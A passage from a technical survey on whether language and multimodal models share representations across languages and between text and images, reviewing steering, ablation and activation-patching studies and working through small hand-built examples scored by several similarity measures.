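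They tested eight concepts, including emotion, age, colour, size and left versus right, with 100 pairs per concept in each modality. For each of 20 prompts, a language model compared the steered output with the unsteered one, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that showed more of a property such as happiness. Half the time, on average, the question was about the opposite property, such as sadness. A correct choice scored 1, and a wrong choice or a tie scored 0. They averaged the scores over the whole range of steering strengths, then divided the transferred vector's average by the native vector's. A ratio of 1 in this table means that the transferred vector steers as well as the native one.

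| Model | Text vectors in images: early, middle, late layers | Image vectors in text: early, middle, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 0.82, 0.84, 0.80 | 0.96, 0.74, 0.83 |
| Emu3.5 | 1.15, 1.23, 0.95 | 0.46, 0.59, 0.87 |
| Liquid | 1.07, 1.29, 1.24 | 0.37, 0.39, 0.91 |

At UniAR's middle layers, vectors transferred from the other modality have 84% of the native vectors' effect on images and 74% on text. The ratios are higher in Emu3.5 and Liquid mostly because native vectors have a weaker effect in those models. Image vectors steered images with an average score of 0.83 in UniAR but only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. Multiplying these scores by the ratios suggests that text vectors had a stronger effect on images in UniAR (about 0.70) than in Emu3.5 (about 0.54).

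These results partly contradict an earlier report. According to Zeng and colleagues, Wang and Li (2026) found that text vectors transferred well to images but image vectors transferred poorly to text. That study mainly used BAGEL, which has separate weights for generating language and images. It also derived even its image vectors from minimal text inputs, and it tested short answers to questions instead of free writing. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. The newer results still show some asymmetry, with the ratio averaging 1.04 from text to images and 0.68 from images to text.

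Transfer also depends on the concept. Emotion averaged 0.95 in both directions. Size averaged 1.12 from text to images but only 0.32 from images to text, and left versus right hardly transferred (0.08 and 0.01).

Zeng and colleagues gave each combination of vector and output its own range of steering strengths, which extended just past the point where the outputs broke down. For image outputs in Emu3.5, the range went up to 1.5 for image vectors and 5 for text vectors, so a ratio near 1 doesn't mean that the two kinds of vector have equal effects at equal strength. The average also includes strengths at which the text was barely readable, and they told the judge to ignore quality. Fluency had already fallen to about three-quarters of its normal level at the strength that steered text best.

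But broken outputs alone probably don't explain the high scores. The left–right vectors from text had the same length as the others and were applied at the same range of strengths, yet they had almost no measurable effect on images. They serve as an informal control, though random vectors would be a more direct one.

### Why a vector may fail to transfer

A low transfer ratio at one range of layers is weak evidence that two modalities represent a concept differently, because the ratio may be high at other layers. UniAR's colour vector from images had a ratio of 0.47 in text at the middle layers and 1.21 at the early ones. In Emu3.5, the ratio for the emotion vector from images rose from 0.59 at the early layers to 1.59 at the late ones.

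The usable steering strengths for text and images can also differ by a factor of ten or more. In UniAR, text outputs needed a range of up to 100, while images broke down within a range of 10 for native vectors and 15 for transferred ones. A strength that works well for images might have almost no effect on text. The effect of steering also depends on position, as the difference between text and image positions in PaliGemma2-3B shows.

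Steering can have an effect that the outcome measure doesn't detect. Zeng and colleagues computed a vector for camera height from images taken above or near the floor. Steering with it changed almost nothing in free writing. They then had UniAR complete "The shot was taken from" and compared the probabilities of "above" and "below". The share for "below" rose from 15% without steering to 89% at a strength of 48, while eight random vectors of the same size had little effect. The change didn't appear in ordinary text because some other word remained the most likely continuation.

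### When the same vector has a different meaning

A transferred vector can have a consistent effect without representing quite the same concept in both settings. Zeng and colleagues computed a vector from English sentences and their French translations, so the pairs differed in language but not in subject matter. When they used this vector to steer UniAR's image generation, a house gained a mansard roof and a parked car became a vintage one. A vector for formal language put people in suits.

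The results show that the model associates the French language with French buildings and formal wording with formal clothing, but not that it has one concept for a French sentence and a French roof, since the two are only related. The same caution applies to emotion and age, where the effects match so well that it is easy to mistake an association for a shared concept.

An image vector for low resolution had a similar effect on writing. With it, one of UniAR's descriptions shrank from 65 words to 36 and mentioned a "blurry" view. Other vectors of the same size, including random ones, left the answers at 57 to 73 words, so the shortening was specific to this direction.

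### Similar effects from dissimilar vectors

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* that two vectors can have nearly the same effect without pointing in nearly the same direction. In three vision-language models, they computed vectors for six emotions from stories and from photographs of faces. To isolate each emotion, they subtracted the average over all six and removed the main directions in which neutral inputs vary.

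They then showed each model new photographs and added a vector at every image position, at a strength of half the average activation length. The table gives the average increase in the log-probability the model assigned to the emotion. An increase of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7. AffectNet and RAF-DB are collections of labelled face photographs.

| Model and photographs | Cosine similarity of text and image vectors | Text vector | Image vector | Random vector | Transfer ratio |
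|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, AffectNet | 0.25 | 4.77 | 4.96 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL, RAF-DB | 0.24 | 6.07 | 5.34 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| InternVL3.5, AffectNet | 0.24 | 1.88 | 2.19 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| InternVL3.5, RAF-DB | 0.23 | 2.40 | 1.88 | 0.07 | 1.28 |
| Ministral-3, AffectNet | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.29 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Ministral-3, RAF-DB | 0.19 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 1.06 |

The text vectors worked about as well as the image vectors, although the angle between them was about 75 to 80 degrees. Both kinds of vector were also selective, in that they lowered the average log-probability of the other five emotions. In another test on Qwen3-VL, image vectors changed the model's answer about emotion on 47% of photographs but its answer about gender on only 2%.

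The large steering strength may make the two kinds of vector look more alike than they are. When Xing and colleagues raised the strength of Qwen3-VL's image vectors fivefold on AffectNet, from 0.1 to 0.5, the effect only tripled, from 1.66 to 4.96. Once the effect starts to level off like this, a weaker vector can have nearly as large an effect as a stronger one.

Two steering vectors can still have the same effect when their cosine similarity is low. For example, in three dimensions, the text vector could be (0.5, 0.87, 0) and the image vector (0.5, 0, 0.87). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.25. If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, the two vectors have exactly the same effect. The second coordinate could reflect the style of the stories, and the third the lighting of the photographs. When α is small, adding αv to the activations changes an output by approximately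 αg·v, where g is the gradient of that output with respect to the activations, so only the part of v along g matters.

Xing and colleagues found evidence that the steering effect of emotion vectors comes mainly from a part shared across models and across text and images. They rotated three models' activations into a common space and averaged each emotion's vectors over all models and over text and image sources. The differences between these averages defined a subspace, and they split each of Qwen3-VL's vectors into a part inside it and a part outside it. The inside part steered slightly better than the original vector, and the outside part had very little effect.

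The sizes of the cosine similarities also fit this explanation. The vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6 with their projections onto the subspace. If the projections of a text vector and an image vector pointed in the same direction and the remainders were unrelated, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The measured values were somewhat lower, at 0.15 to 0.31, which is consistent with projections that pointed in only roughly the same direction.

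Cosine similarity also poorly predicts the strength of an effect in other comparisons. InternVL3.5's image vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with Qwen3-VL's own vectors. Adding them directly to Qwen3-VL raised the log-probability of the emotion by 4.83. Rotating them with a map fitted on neutral faces increased the similarity to 0.83 but reduced the effect to 4.46. Among the generators, Zeng and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.38 between the similarity of text and image vectors and the transfer ratio.

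### Does the model normally use the direction?

Successful steering shows that later layers respond similarly to a direction in both settings. It doesn't show that ordinary images change the activations along a direction learned from text. A model could represent happiness along (1, 0) in text and (0, 1) in images, with later layers adding the two coordinates. Each vector would then steer the model equally well in both modalities, even though the two vectors are orthogonal.

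The subspace experiment does not rule this out. In the two-coordinate example, the text and image vectors average to (0.5, 0.5). The component of the text vector along this average has the full effect, and the remainder, (0.5, −0.5), has none. Xing and colleagues observed the same pattern.

An image vector is the average difference between two sets of images, such as happy and sad ones. Its cosine similarity with the text vector gives the share of that difference that lies along the text direction. In UniAR's middle layers, the similarity for emotion was 0.47. Happy and sad images therefore differ along the text direction, even though the average happy image was 53 times farther from the average happy sentence than from the average sad image.

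In Liquid, by contrast, the middle-layer text vector for emotion steered images about as well as the native vector (a ratio of 1.03), but the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.02, no more than chance would give. Noise in the image vector can't fully explain the low similarity. Zeng and colleagues found that some image vectors in Liquid and Emu3.5 were unstable, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.45 between vectors computed from two halves of the pairs. But independent noise of that size would lower the similarity with a text vector by only about a fifth. So adding the text vector makes Liquid draw happier pictures, even though the model's activations for happy and sad pictures hardly differ along that direction.

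Even where ordinary images vary along the text direction, the model may not rely on that variation to recognise or draw an emotion. To test this, researchers have to remove or replace the variation and see what the model can no longer do.

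## Ablation and patching: does the model use the shared part?

Researchers can check whether a model uses a shared direction by strengthening it, removing it, or replacing its value with the value from an input in another language. These interventions test different things, and a direction can pass one test and fail the others.

### Three causal questions

Let s = u·h be the strength of a direction u, of length 1, in the activation h. Researchers change s, leave the rest of h unchanged, and continue the forward pass.

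| Question | Intervention on a French input | Result that counts as yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can the direction produce the effect? | Raise s where the concept is absent | The output gains the concept |
| Does the model need it on ordinary inputs? | Ablation: lower s where the concept is present | The output loses the concept but is otherwise normal |
| Can the English value replace the French one? | Patching: set s to the value from an English input | The French output changes as if someone had changed the French text |

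In activation patching, researchers often replace the whole vector at a token position instead of a single strength. This requires the two inputs to have corresponding positions. Two prompts built from the same template do, but a photograph and its caption usually don't.

The answers to the first two questions can differ. In the earlier example of a model with perpendicular directions for happiness in text and images, adding the text direction makes a picture happier, but removing it from an ordinary happy picture does nothing.

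A model can also rely on the same direction in two languages but use different values along it. Suppose the value along this direction, s, is 0 for singular and 2 for plural in English, but 2 for singular and 4 for plural in French. Lowering s to a language's own singular value removes the plural in that language. But patching the English plural value, 2, into a plural French sentence makes it singular.

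Studies don't always test sufficiency and necessity in the same language. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls features sufficient if activating them improves reasoning in a low-resource language, and necessary if suppressing them harms reasoning in a high-resource one. Features could meet both conditions even if the model never uses them in the low-resource language without intervention.

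### Grammar features in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann and colleagues looked for shared features for number, gender, tense and other grammatical concepts. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text is over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. For each model, they trained a dictionary of about 33,000 features on activations from layer 16, the middle of the network, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text.

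They located the features for each concept in three steps.

1. They took sentences with grammatical labels in Aya's 23 languages, added up each sentence's activations over its tokens, and trained a linear probe for each concept and language.
2. They estimated how much each feature affects the probe's score. If a feature's strength is a on one input and a′ on a contrasting one, the effect of patching it is roughly (a′ − a) times the slope of the score with respect to that strength. This method, attribution patching, avoids a separate run for every feature. They used slopes at ten points between a and a′ to make the estimate more accurate.
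3. They kept the 32 features with the largest effects on each probe.

The overlap between languages, measured by the Jaccard index, was up to 50%, which means that two sets of 32 features shared about 21. Random sets would almost never share any. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Overlap was about as high in Llama as in Aya, so high overlap doesn't seem to require a balanced mix of training languages.

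Some of these features are shared by more than one concept. The sets of multilingual features for two grammatical values overlapped by 13.9% on average, and those for masculine and singular overlapped by 40.6%. Some overlap is natural, since words such as the French "il" express both, but it means a feature shared across languages is not necessarily specific to gender.

The researchers then removed groups of features and tested the probes again. Removing every feature that ranked in the top 32 for at least two languages cut the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features cut it to 64%. The probes depended much less on features that ranked highly in only one language. This comparison would be more convincing if the two groups had started with equal total effects, because features that rank highly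 in many languages may also be stronger in each one.

This ablation shows that the probes need the shared features, but not that the model needs them. Brinkmann and colleagues selected the features for their effect on the probes and then measured the damage on the same probes. They noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe did not have a similar effect on the text the model generated.

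Their second experiment did change the model's text. While the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set one shared feature for tense, gender or number to a multiple of the highest strength they had seen in 20 million tokens. They then fed the translation back into the unmodified model and checked whether the probe classified it differently from the normal translation. They used 64 examples per setting. Changing a single feature was often enough to change the translation as intended, for example by producing a masculine pronoun instead of a feminine one, though for some concepts it often failed. The outputs of probes for other concepts rarely changed, which is evidence that the effect was specific.

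The researchers had to tune the intervention strength for each concept and language, and some interventions produced nonsense. The experiment shows that one feature can change grammar in several languages. To find out whether the model needs that feature, they would have to remove it during ordinary translation.

### Separating the language from the word

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) patched whole states between translation prompts. Each prompt gave five translated words as examples and then a new word to translate. One prompt might ask the model to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt, wrote it into the second at the same layer, and measured the probability of each possible answer. They averaged the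 results over 200 pairs of prompts in Llama 2 7B.

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "Book" in Italian |

A patch in the second range changes the language of the answer but not its meaning. By then, the last position contains the instruction to answer in Italian but has not yet received the concept from the word's position. This middle range was less distinct in Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5. The order in which the last position receives the language and the concept may also depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite Fierro and colleagues, who found the reverse order for factual questions.

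Two explanations fit this pattern. The model may represent the concept of a book independently of language and produce an Italian word for it at the end. Or it may represent a specifically German version of the concept and use a separate route from German to Italian.

### Averaging a concept over languages

To decide between these accounts, Dumas and colleagues patched the state at the position of the word to be translated, at a given layer and all later ones. When the state came from a single German–Italian prompt, the model answered "book" in Chinese if the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. This result is consistent with both accounts, so they next patched in the average of states from five prompts with different input and output languages.

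If each state for "book" is a concept part, c, plus a language part, lᵢ, as in the earlier example of Ottawa, the average keeps all of c:

(1/5) Σ (c + lᵢ) = c + (1/5) Σ lᵢ.

If the five language parts are perpendicular and equally long, their average is only 45% as long as each one. If "book" is a different vector in each language, and these five vectors are perpendicular, the average contains only a fifth of each. Later layers that respond to a concept only above half its usual strength will then not respond to "book" in any language.

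The average state made the correct Chinese word more likely in Llama 2 and in the other models the researchers tested, including Aya 23. To test whether averaging helps simply by cancelling noise from the example words, they also averaged over five German–Italian prompts with different examples, which brought no gain. They compare the benefit of mixing languages to a majority vote, in which the other languages outweigh one that represents the concept poorly. When they put average states into prompts for a definition, the model's definitions were about as good as when the prompt contained the word itself.

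This is good evidence against wholly separate representations, but it assumes that weak signals have no effect on later layers. If the model had a separate route into Chinese from each language and added the routes' outputs, five routes at a fifth of their strength would have the same effect as one at full strength. The result is also consistent with a mixture, in which a concept has a common part and a smaller part specific to each language.

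A more practical concern is that one of the five source prompts had Chinese as its input language, so that prompt's state came from the word the model was supposed to produce.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided this problem by averaging only over non-English languages that did not appear in the target prompt. They tested 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B on 398 nouns with human translations, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word matched. For most language pairs, the model was at least about as accurate with the average state as when it translated the same word normally, and this was already true early in training.

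Patching can raise accuracy without making the model better at translating. When EuroLLM translates from French to English, it sometimes copies a word that exists in both languages, so "coin" stays "coin" instead of becoming "corner". Körner and colleagues found that some of the gains came from translating such words instead of copying them, or from choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word. A state averaged over other languages probably contains too little of the French spelling for the model to copy it.

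### Replacing one part of the antonym prompt

Anthropic's researchers used features to replace smaller parts of a computation. They made three kinds of change while Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the prompt about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese.

| Part replaced | Intervention | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Suppress the antonym features in the middle layers and add synonym features | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
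| Operand | Replace early features for small size with features for heat | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | Replace early features that detect the prompt's language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, so the first two rows show that features recorded in English can have the same effect in French and Chinese. But the researchers set the synonym features to six times their strength in the original prompt, and the answer switched at about four times that strength. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the features' ordinary English values can replace the French ones. The features may capture only part of the operation. If so, the researchers would have to amplify that part to outweigh the rest.

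The switch occurred at about the same strength in every language, which suggests that later layers respond to these features similarly. At the output, however, the shared features for largeness often have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its translations.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* used a small set of features in the final layers, rather than the first few, to change the output language. Both results can hold if early features identify the prompt's language and late features help choose words in that language.

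### A layer map of language and content

A patch may improve an output because it supplies the right content or because it supplies a general instruction, such as "answer in English". In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer separated these effects by changing where the patch came from. They chose passages that a model translated well in one direction and poorly in another. One layer at a time, they replaced the last-token state of the poor translation with the state from either the good translation of the same passage or a good translation of a different passage.

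The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B when the good direction was into English and the poor one was into another language. The chrF++ score measures how closely the characters and words in the output match those in the English reference translation.

| Source of the patched state | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 | Gain at layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same passage | 8.0 | 28.5 | 36.1 |
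| Different passage | 7.8 | 28.5 | 31.8 |

At layer 16, the patch makes the model write English, whichever passage the state comes from. The passage's content begins to matter at layer 17. At layer 16, adding the average difference between good and poor states has about the same effect as replacing the state, so the switch to English behaves like a single direction.

The researchers found the same layer for content in a reading test. They took multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and patched states from the first language into the second. Accuracy rose from 22% when they patched at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. When the states came from other questions, accuracy stayed near 25%, the rate for guessing among four options. This shows that an answer can be transferred between languages, but it is weaker evidence that the languages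 share a representation of the passage, because the patched state might contain little more than the letter of the chosen option.

The model mostly selected a particular non-English language later, around layer 24, and patches influenced this selection less. At most 12% of outputs switched between Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, and 8% between Russian and Ukrainian. The three stages occurred in the same order in two other models, at layers 18, 19 and 28 in Qwen3.5-9B and layers 13, 14 and 24 in Llama-3.1-8B.

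Dumas and colleagues also found that language came before content, but their patches switched the answer to Italian as early as layer 12. Part of the difference may be that they measured only the first token of a single word, while Qian and Scherrer measured the language of whole passages, which can return to the prompt's language after the first few words.

### Backups and general damage

Ablation can miss a component that the model uses if another component does the same job. Suppose feature p marks the plural in English, while p and q both mark it in French, and the model writes a plural whenever either is active. Removing p destroys the English plural but leaves the French one intact, so p looks specific to English, although it is active in both languages and could produce the plural alone in either. Removing p and q together would reveal the backup, as would activating p in a singular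 French sentence.

The backup may also be at another token position. Fifty dictionary features near layer 24 account for over 90% of the average difference between the model's Swedish and Nynorsk states, yet replacing the entire last-token state rarely changes which of the two languages the model writes. Qian and Scherrer warn that such a negative result doesn't mean the signal is absent from the model, since other positions may carry it.

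The opposite error is to conclude that a feature is necessary for a task when changing it damages the model's output in general. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, searched Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B for features that help to start a translation. In each model, 22 features passed their activation and consistency tests in all four combinations of prompt, source and target language. The researchers then doubled each feature or set it to zero, and measured translation quality with COMET. The table gives the average change over the four combinations for some of the features.

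| Feature | Doubled | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, feature 5717 | +4.0 | −3.8 |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, feature 348 | −8.7 | −6.7 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, feature 2456 | +1.4 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, feature 273 | −3.2 | −16.7 |

Ablating feature 273 harms Gemma 3's translations more than ablating any other feature tested, but doubling it also makes them worse, so the model probably needs it at its normal strength for something more general. Ablating feature 5717 or 2456 lowers translation quality and doubling it raises quality, a pattern that held in nearly all of 23 language settings. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that only one of the 22 features in each model has a robust effect. That feature stands out less in Gemma 3, where six others also had effects in the expected direction in all four combinations, though smaller ones.

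For the other 21 features in each model, recurrence across languages poorly predicted how much a feature mattered. An activation-based overlap score would count all 22 features as shared.

### Unnatural states and imperfect dictionaries

Setting a feature to zero can create a state that never occurs in normal use. If a feature has a strength of 5 in singular sentences and 6 in plural ones, zero is far from both values, so a failure at zero is weak evidence that the model uses the feature to track grammatical number. Patching in the value from a matched singular sentence would be a better test because it replaces 6 with 5.

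Averages of several states are also unnatural, and usually shorter than the originals, so Qian and Scherrer rescaled their average state to the usual length. Unnatural states matter less in the averaging test of Dumas and colleagues, because they would more likely harm a translation than improve it. The problem matters more for features at six times their normal strength, which could affect the output through routes that ordinary inputs don't use.

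Patching through a dictionary can change the output even if the edit itself does nothing, because replacing h with an edited version of its reconstruction, ĥ, also removes the error, h − ĥ. Brinkmann and colleagues avoided this by adding the original error back. However, any trace of the concept in the error then survives an ablation, so a feature can look less necessary than the concept is.

Reconstruction quality also varies between languages. Brinkmann and colleagues measured how much of its ability to predict text the model kept when they replaced its activations with reconstructions, on a scale where 1 is the original model and 0 is a model with those activations set to zero. Their Llama dictionary scored 0.93 in English and French, 0.85 in Turkish and 0.81 in Chinese, so a weaker effect in Chinese could come from the dictionary. Results can also depend on how the activations are scaled.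 In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), patching normalised activations instead of raw ones changed the number of shared features and reversed the result at several layers.

Even an accurate dictionary can miss a direction that causally affects the output. In Gemma 3 4B, at the layers Qian and Scherrer tested, the reconstruction error was only 4–10% as long as the activation. Patching whole states into prompts for other languages made 76–97% of outputs English, but adding or removing the language features they selected left that share at 0–5%, the same as with no intervention. At the layers where the switch occurs, the 50 best features accounted for only about half of the direction that produces it. A single vector was enough to switch the language, but a search for shared features would have missed it.

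## Four small artificial cases scored by every measure

In a real model, nobody knows in advance how much two languages share representations, so when two measures disagree it is hard to tell which one is misleading. Networks small enough to write out by hand avoid this problem, because we know every activation and weight. Each of the four cases compares English with an invented language B, which could equally stand for photographs.

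### The set-up

Each language has words for east, north, west and south. In English, their activations are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and some cases add further coordinates. Each output word's score is the dot product of its own weights with the activation. The network answers with the highest-scoring word in the prompt's language. We can assume another part of the network identifies that language. The network answers correctly in both languages in all four cases.

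The causal tests intervene on B prompts in three ways:

- Steering adds the English activation for "east" minus the one for "west", scaled to length 1. For the transfer ratio, the effect is the rise in the score of B's word for "east".
- Patching replaces B's whole activation with the English activation for some word, and succeeds if the network then gives B's translation of that word.
- Ablation sets the first coordinate to zero. In English this destroys "east" and "west" but leaves "north" and "south" intact.

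The dictionary comes from English text alone. It has one feature for each compass direction, and a feature fires when the dot product of its direction with the activation is positive. If a neuron never varies in one language, its correlation is undefined and counts as 0 in the average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). Adding even a little unrelated noise would give a correlation near 0 anyway.

ILO needs different settings here from the usual ones. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the harmonic mean of bridge and reachability. A point counts as a bridge only if its neighbours include a minimum number of other languages. Holmström and colleagues used five neighbours and a minimum of three other languages, which would give 0 for any comparison of two languages. The scores here use three neighbours and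 a minimum of one other language.

### Case 1: a rotated copy

B's activations for east, north, west and south are the English ones turned by 90 degrees: (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). The weights of B's output words are turned as well.

In both languages, opposite words have a dot product of −1 and neighbouring words have a dot product of 0, so CKA is 1. Each word also has the same two nearest neighbours in both languages (for "east", these are "north" and "south"), so mutual kNN with k = 2 is also 1.

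With only four words, neither score would be convincing in a real study. The chance level of mutual kNN is 2/3 here. With k = 3, the score would be 1 whatever the activations, because, as Koepke and colleagues point out, mutual kNN always reaches 1 when k covers the whole collection. With k = 1, the score would depend on how ties are broken, because every word has two equally near neighbours. A fixed rule like the one Shi and colleagues specify could give 1, while breaking ties at random would give 0.5 on average. Of the 24 ways to pair the words, 8 give a CKA of 1 and the other 16 give 0.5. Debiased CKA handles this better, because it gives 1 for the correct pairing and averages exactly 0 over all 24.

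The measures that compare the same coordinates across languages all give 0. Over the four words, the first neuron's values are 1, 0, −1, 0 in English and 0, −1, 0, 1 in B, so its correlation is 0, as is the second neuron's. English "east" has a cosine similarity of 0 with its translation but 1 with B's word for "south", so retrieval finds none of the four translations. The word for "east" activates the dictionary's east feature in English and its north feature in B. The Jaccard index is therefore 0 for every translation, below the average of 0.33 for mismatched words.

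ILO, however, is 1. The two languages occupy the same four points, so every English word has a B word in the same place, but that B word is never its translation.

Adding the English vector for east, (1, 0), to a B activation raises the score of "south" and leaves that of "east" unchanged. Patching in English "east" also makes the network answer "south" in B, and ablating the first coordinate destroys B's "north" and "south". Only the claim about geometry is true in this case.

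Separately trained models can differ in this way. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) cites an earlier finding that independently trained word embeddings for different languages match after a rotation. There is also some evidence for rotations inside a single model. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, looked for grammatical and lexical structure in multilingual BERT's activations for nine languages. Languages closely related to English needed no transformation, but learning a separate orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) helped for the others. A quarter turn is an extreme example. Languages in the middle layers of XLM-R differ by the equivalent of less than five degrees, which is much closer to the next case.

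### Case 2: displaced languages

Both languages use the original compass points, with an added third coordinate that is −5 in English and +5 in B. "East" is (1, 0, −5) in English and (1, 0, 5) in B. In both languages, the output words depend only on the first two coordinates.

The third coordinate is constant within each language. Centring removes it, so CKA is 1. It doesn't affect distances within a language, so mutual kNN is also 1. ANC is 0.67, because the first two coordinates have correlations of 1 but the third, being constant, counts as 0.

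The cosine similarity between English "east" and its translation is −24/26, or −0.92. This is higher than the −0.96 for B's "north" and "south" and the −1 for B's "west", so retrieval finds all four translations. But the margin is only 0.04, and a little noise could reverse the order. Subtracting each language's mean would widen the margin to 1.

ILO is 0. English "east" is at most 2 units from any other English word but at least 10 from every B word, so all three of its nearest neighbours are English. With four neighbours instead of three, ILO would be 1, because each word has only three others in its own language. The centred version of ILO that Holmström and colleagues report would still be 0 with three neighbours, because subtracting one overall mean from every activation doesn't change the distance between the languages.

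The English dictionary can absorb the constant −5 in its bias, so only the east feature fires on "east" in either language, and the Jaccard index is 1. A dictionary trained on both languages might add one feature for each offset. "East" would then activate two features in each language, one of them shared, so the index would be 0.33. As in the earlier earthquake example, the dictionary could also learn a separate feature for every word in each language, which would reduce the index to 0.

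Steering has a transfer ratio of 1, because the subtraction cancels the third coordinate and the first coordinate has the same effect in both languages. Patching gives the right word every time, although in a real model the English value of the third coordinate might also switch the answer into English. Ablation destroys "east" and "west" in B, as it does in English. All four claims about sharing are true here, at least for the coordinates that carry the content.

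Chang and colleagues' results for XLM-R fit this case well. They projected activations in one language onto another language's subspace, which discards everything outside it. The subspaces had a median of 335 dimensions out of 768, so a poor match would have removed a lot of information. Predictions became much worse when the subspace passed through the other language's mean. When they shifted it to pass through the original language's mean, predictions in the middle layers were only moderately worse than with the original language's own subspace.

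### Case 3: an unused copy

The first two coordinates now hold a copy of the compass that both languages share, and the next two hold a copy that only B uses. "East" is (1, 0, 0, 0) in English and (1, 0, 1, 0) in B. English output words depend on the shared copy, and B's output words depend only on B's own copy.

Almost every measure of activations suggests that the languages share their representation. All the dot products in B are exactly twice the English ones, so CKA and mutual kNN are both 1. Each word has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its translation and no more than 0 with anything else, so retrieval is perfect and ILO is 1. The dictionary has no features for the private copy, so the same features fire in both languages and the Jaccard index is 1. ANC is 0.50 because the two private neurons are constant in English.

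Neither adding the English steering vector, (1, 0, 0, 0), nor ablating it changes B's answers, because B's output words don't depend on that coordinate. Patching in a whole English activation sets the private copy to zero, so B's four words tie and the network gives no answer. In this case the languages share units, geometry and directions, but the common direction has no causal effect on B's answers. A probe trained on the English activations would still classify B perfectly.

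Transfer also depends on direction. B's steering vector is (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). It includes the common coordinate, so it raises the score of English "east" by 0.71. The transfer ratio is therefore 0.71 from B to English but 0 from English to B, although the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.71 in either direction.

The dictionary's reconstruction error would reveal the private copy, because the dictionary reconstructs English perfectly but misses half of the squared length of every B activation.

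A milder version of this may occur when models recall facts. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, decoded the activations of Llama-3.2-3B into words at each layer while it completed factual statements in several languages. In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the correct English word ranked first around layer 21, but the correct word in the prompt's language never did. The researchers then added the average difference between activations on translation prompts and on factual prompts to the model's activations. Among cases where the model had formed the correct English answer, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. The model therefore had a connection to the output but underused it, whereas in the artificial case the connection is missing.

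The gap between activity and effect also appears among the features of a dictionary. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features whose activations match their apparent meaning are often poor for steering, while features whose effects on the output match that meaning work much better.

### Case 4: an unused reader

"East" is again (1, 0, 0, 0) in English, but B's activation is (0, 0, 1, 0), entirely in the private copy. The output weights for B's words read both copies, so the weights for "east" are (1, 0, 1, 0).

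CKA and mutual kNN are still 1, because each language has a complete compass. ANC is 0, because no neuron varies in both languages. The English dictionary's features never fire on B. Every English word has a cosine similarity of 0 with every B word, so all the candidates tie. *MEXA* (2024) counts ties as failures, so retrieval under its rule finds none of the four words.

ILO is 1 however the ties are broken. English "north" and "south" and all four B words are equally close to English "east", and "west" is farther away, so any three neighbours drawn from those six include at least one B word.

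The English vector steers B as well as B's own vector does, so the transfer ratio is 1 even though the two vectors are perpendicular. Patching in an English activation also gives the right answer every time. Ablating the first coordinate changes nothing in B, because that coordinate is always zero for B's own inputs. English and B share the same geometry but use different units and directions.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction dormant if ordinary inputs don't change it enough to matter but an artificial change can affect the output. They call a direction causally disconnected if changing it never affects the output. In their example, a network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore x and comes entirely from the third value. The first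 value is disconnected and the second is dormant.

Patching along the sum of the first two directions still changes the output as if the input had changed. Patching from x = 3 into x = 1 replaces the part of (1, 0, 1) along (0.71, 0.71, 0) with the corresponding part of (3, 0, 3), which gives (2, 1, 1) and an output of 3. The disconnected value differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds part of that difference to the dormant value, which affects the output. A search that optimises a "shared" direction for its causal effect could therefore find one that the network never uses.

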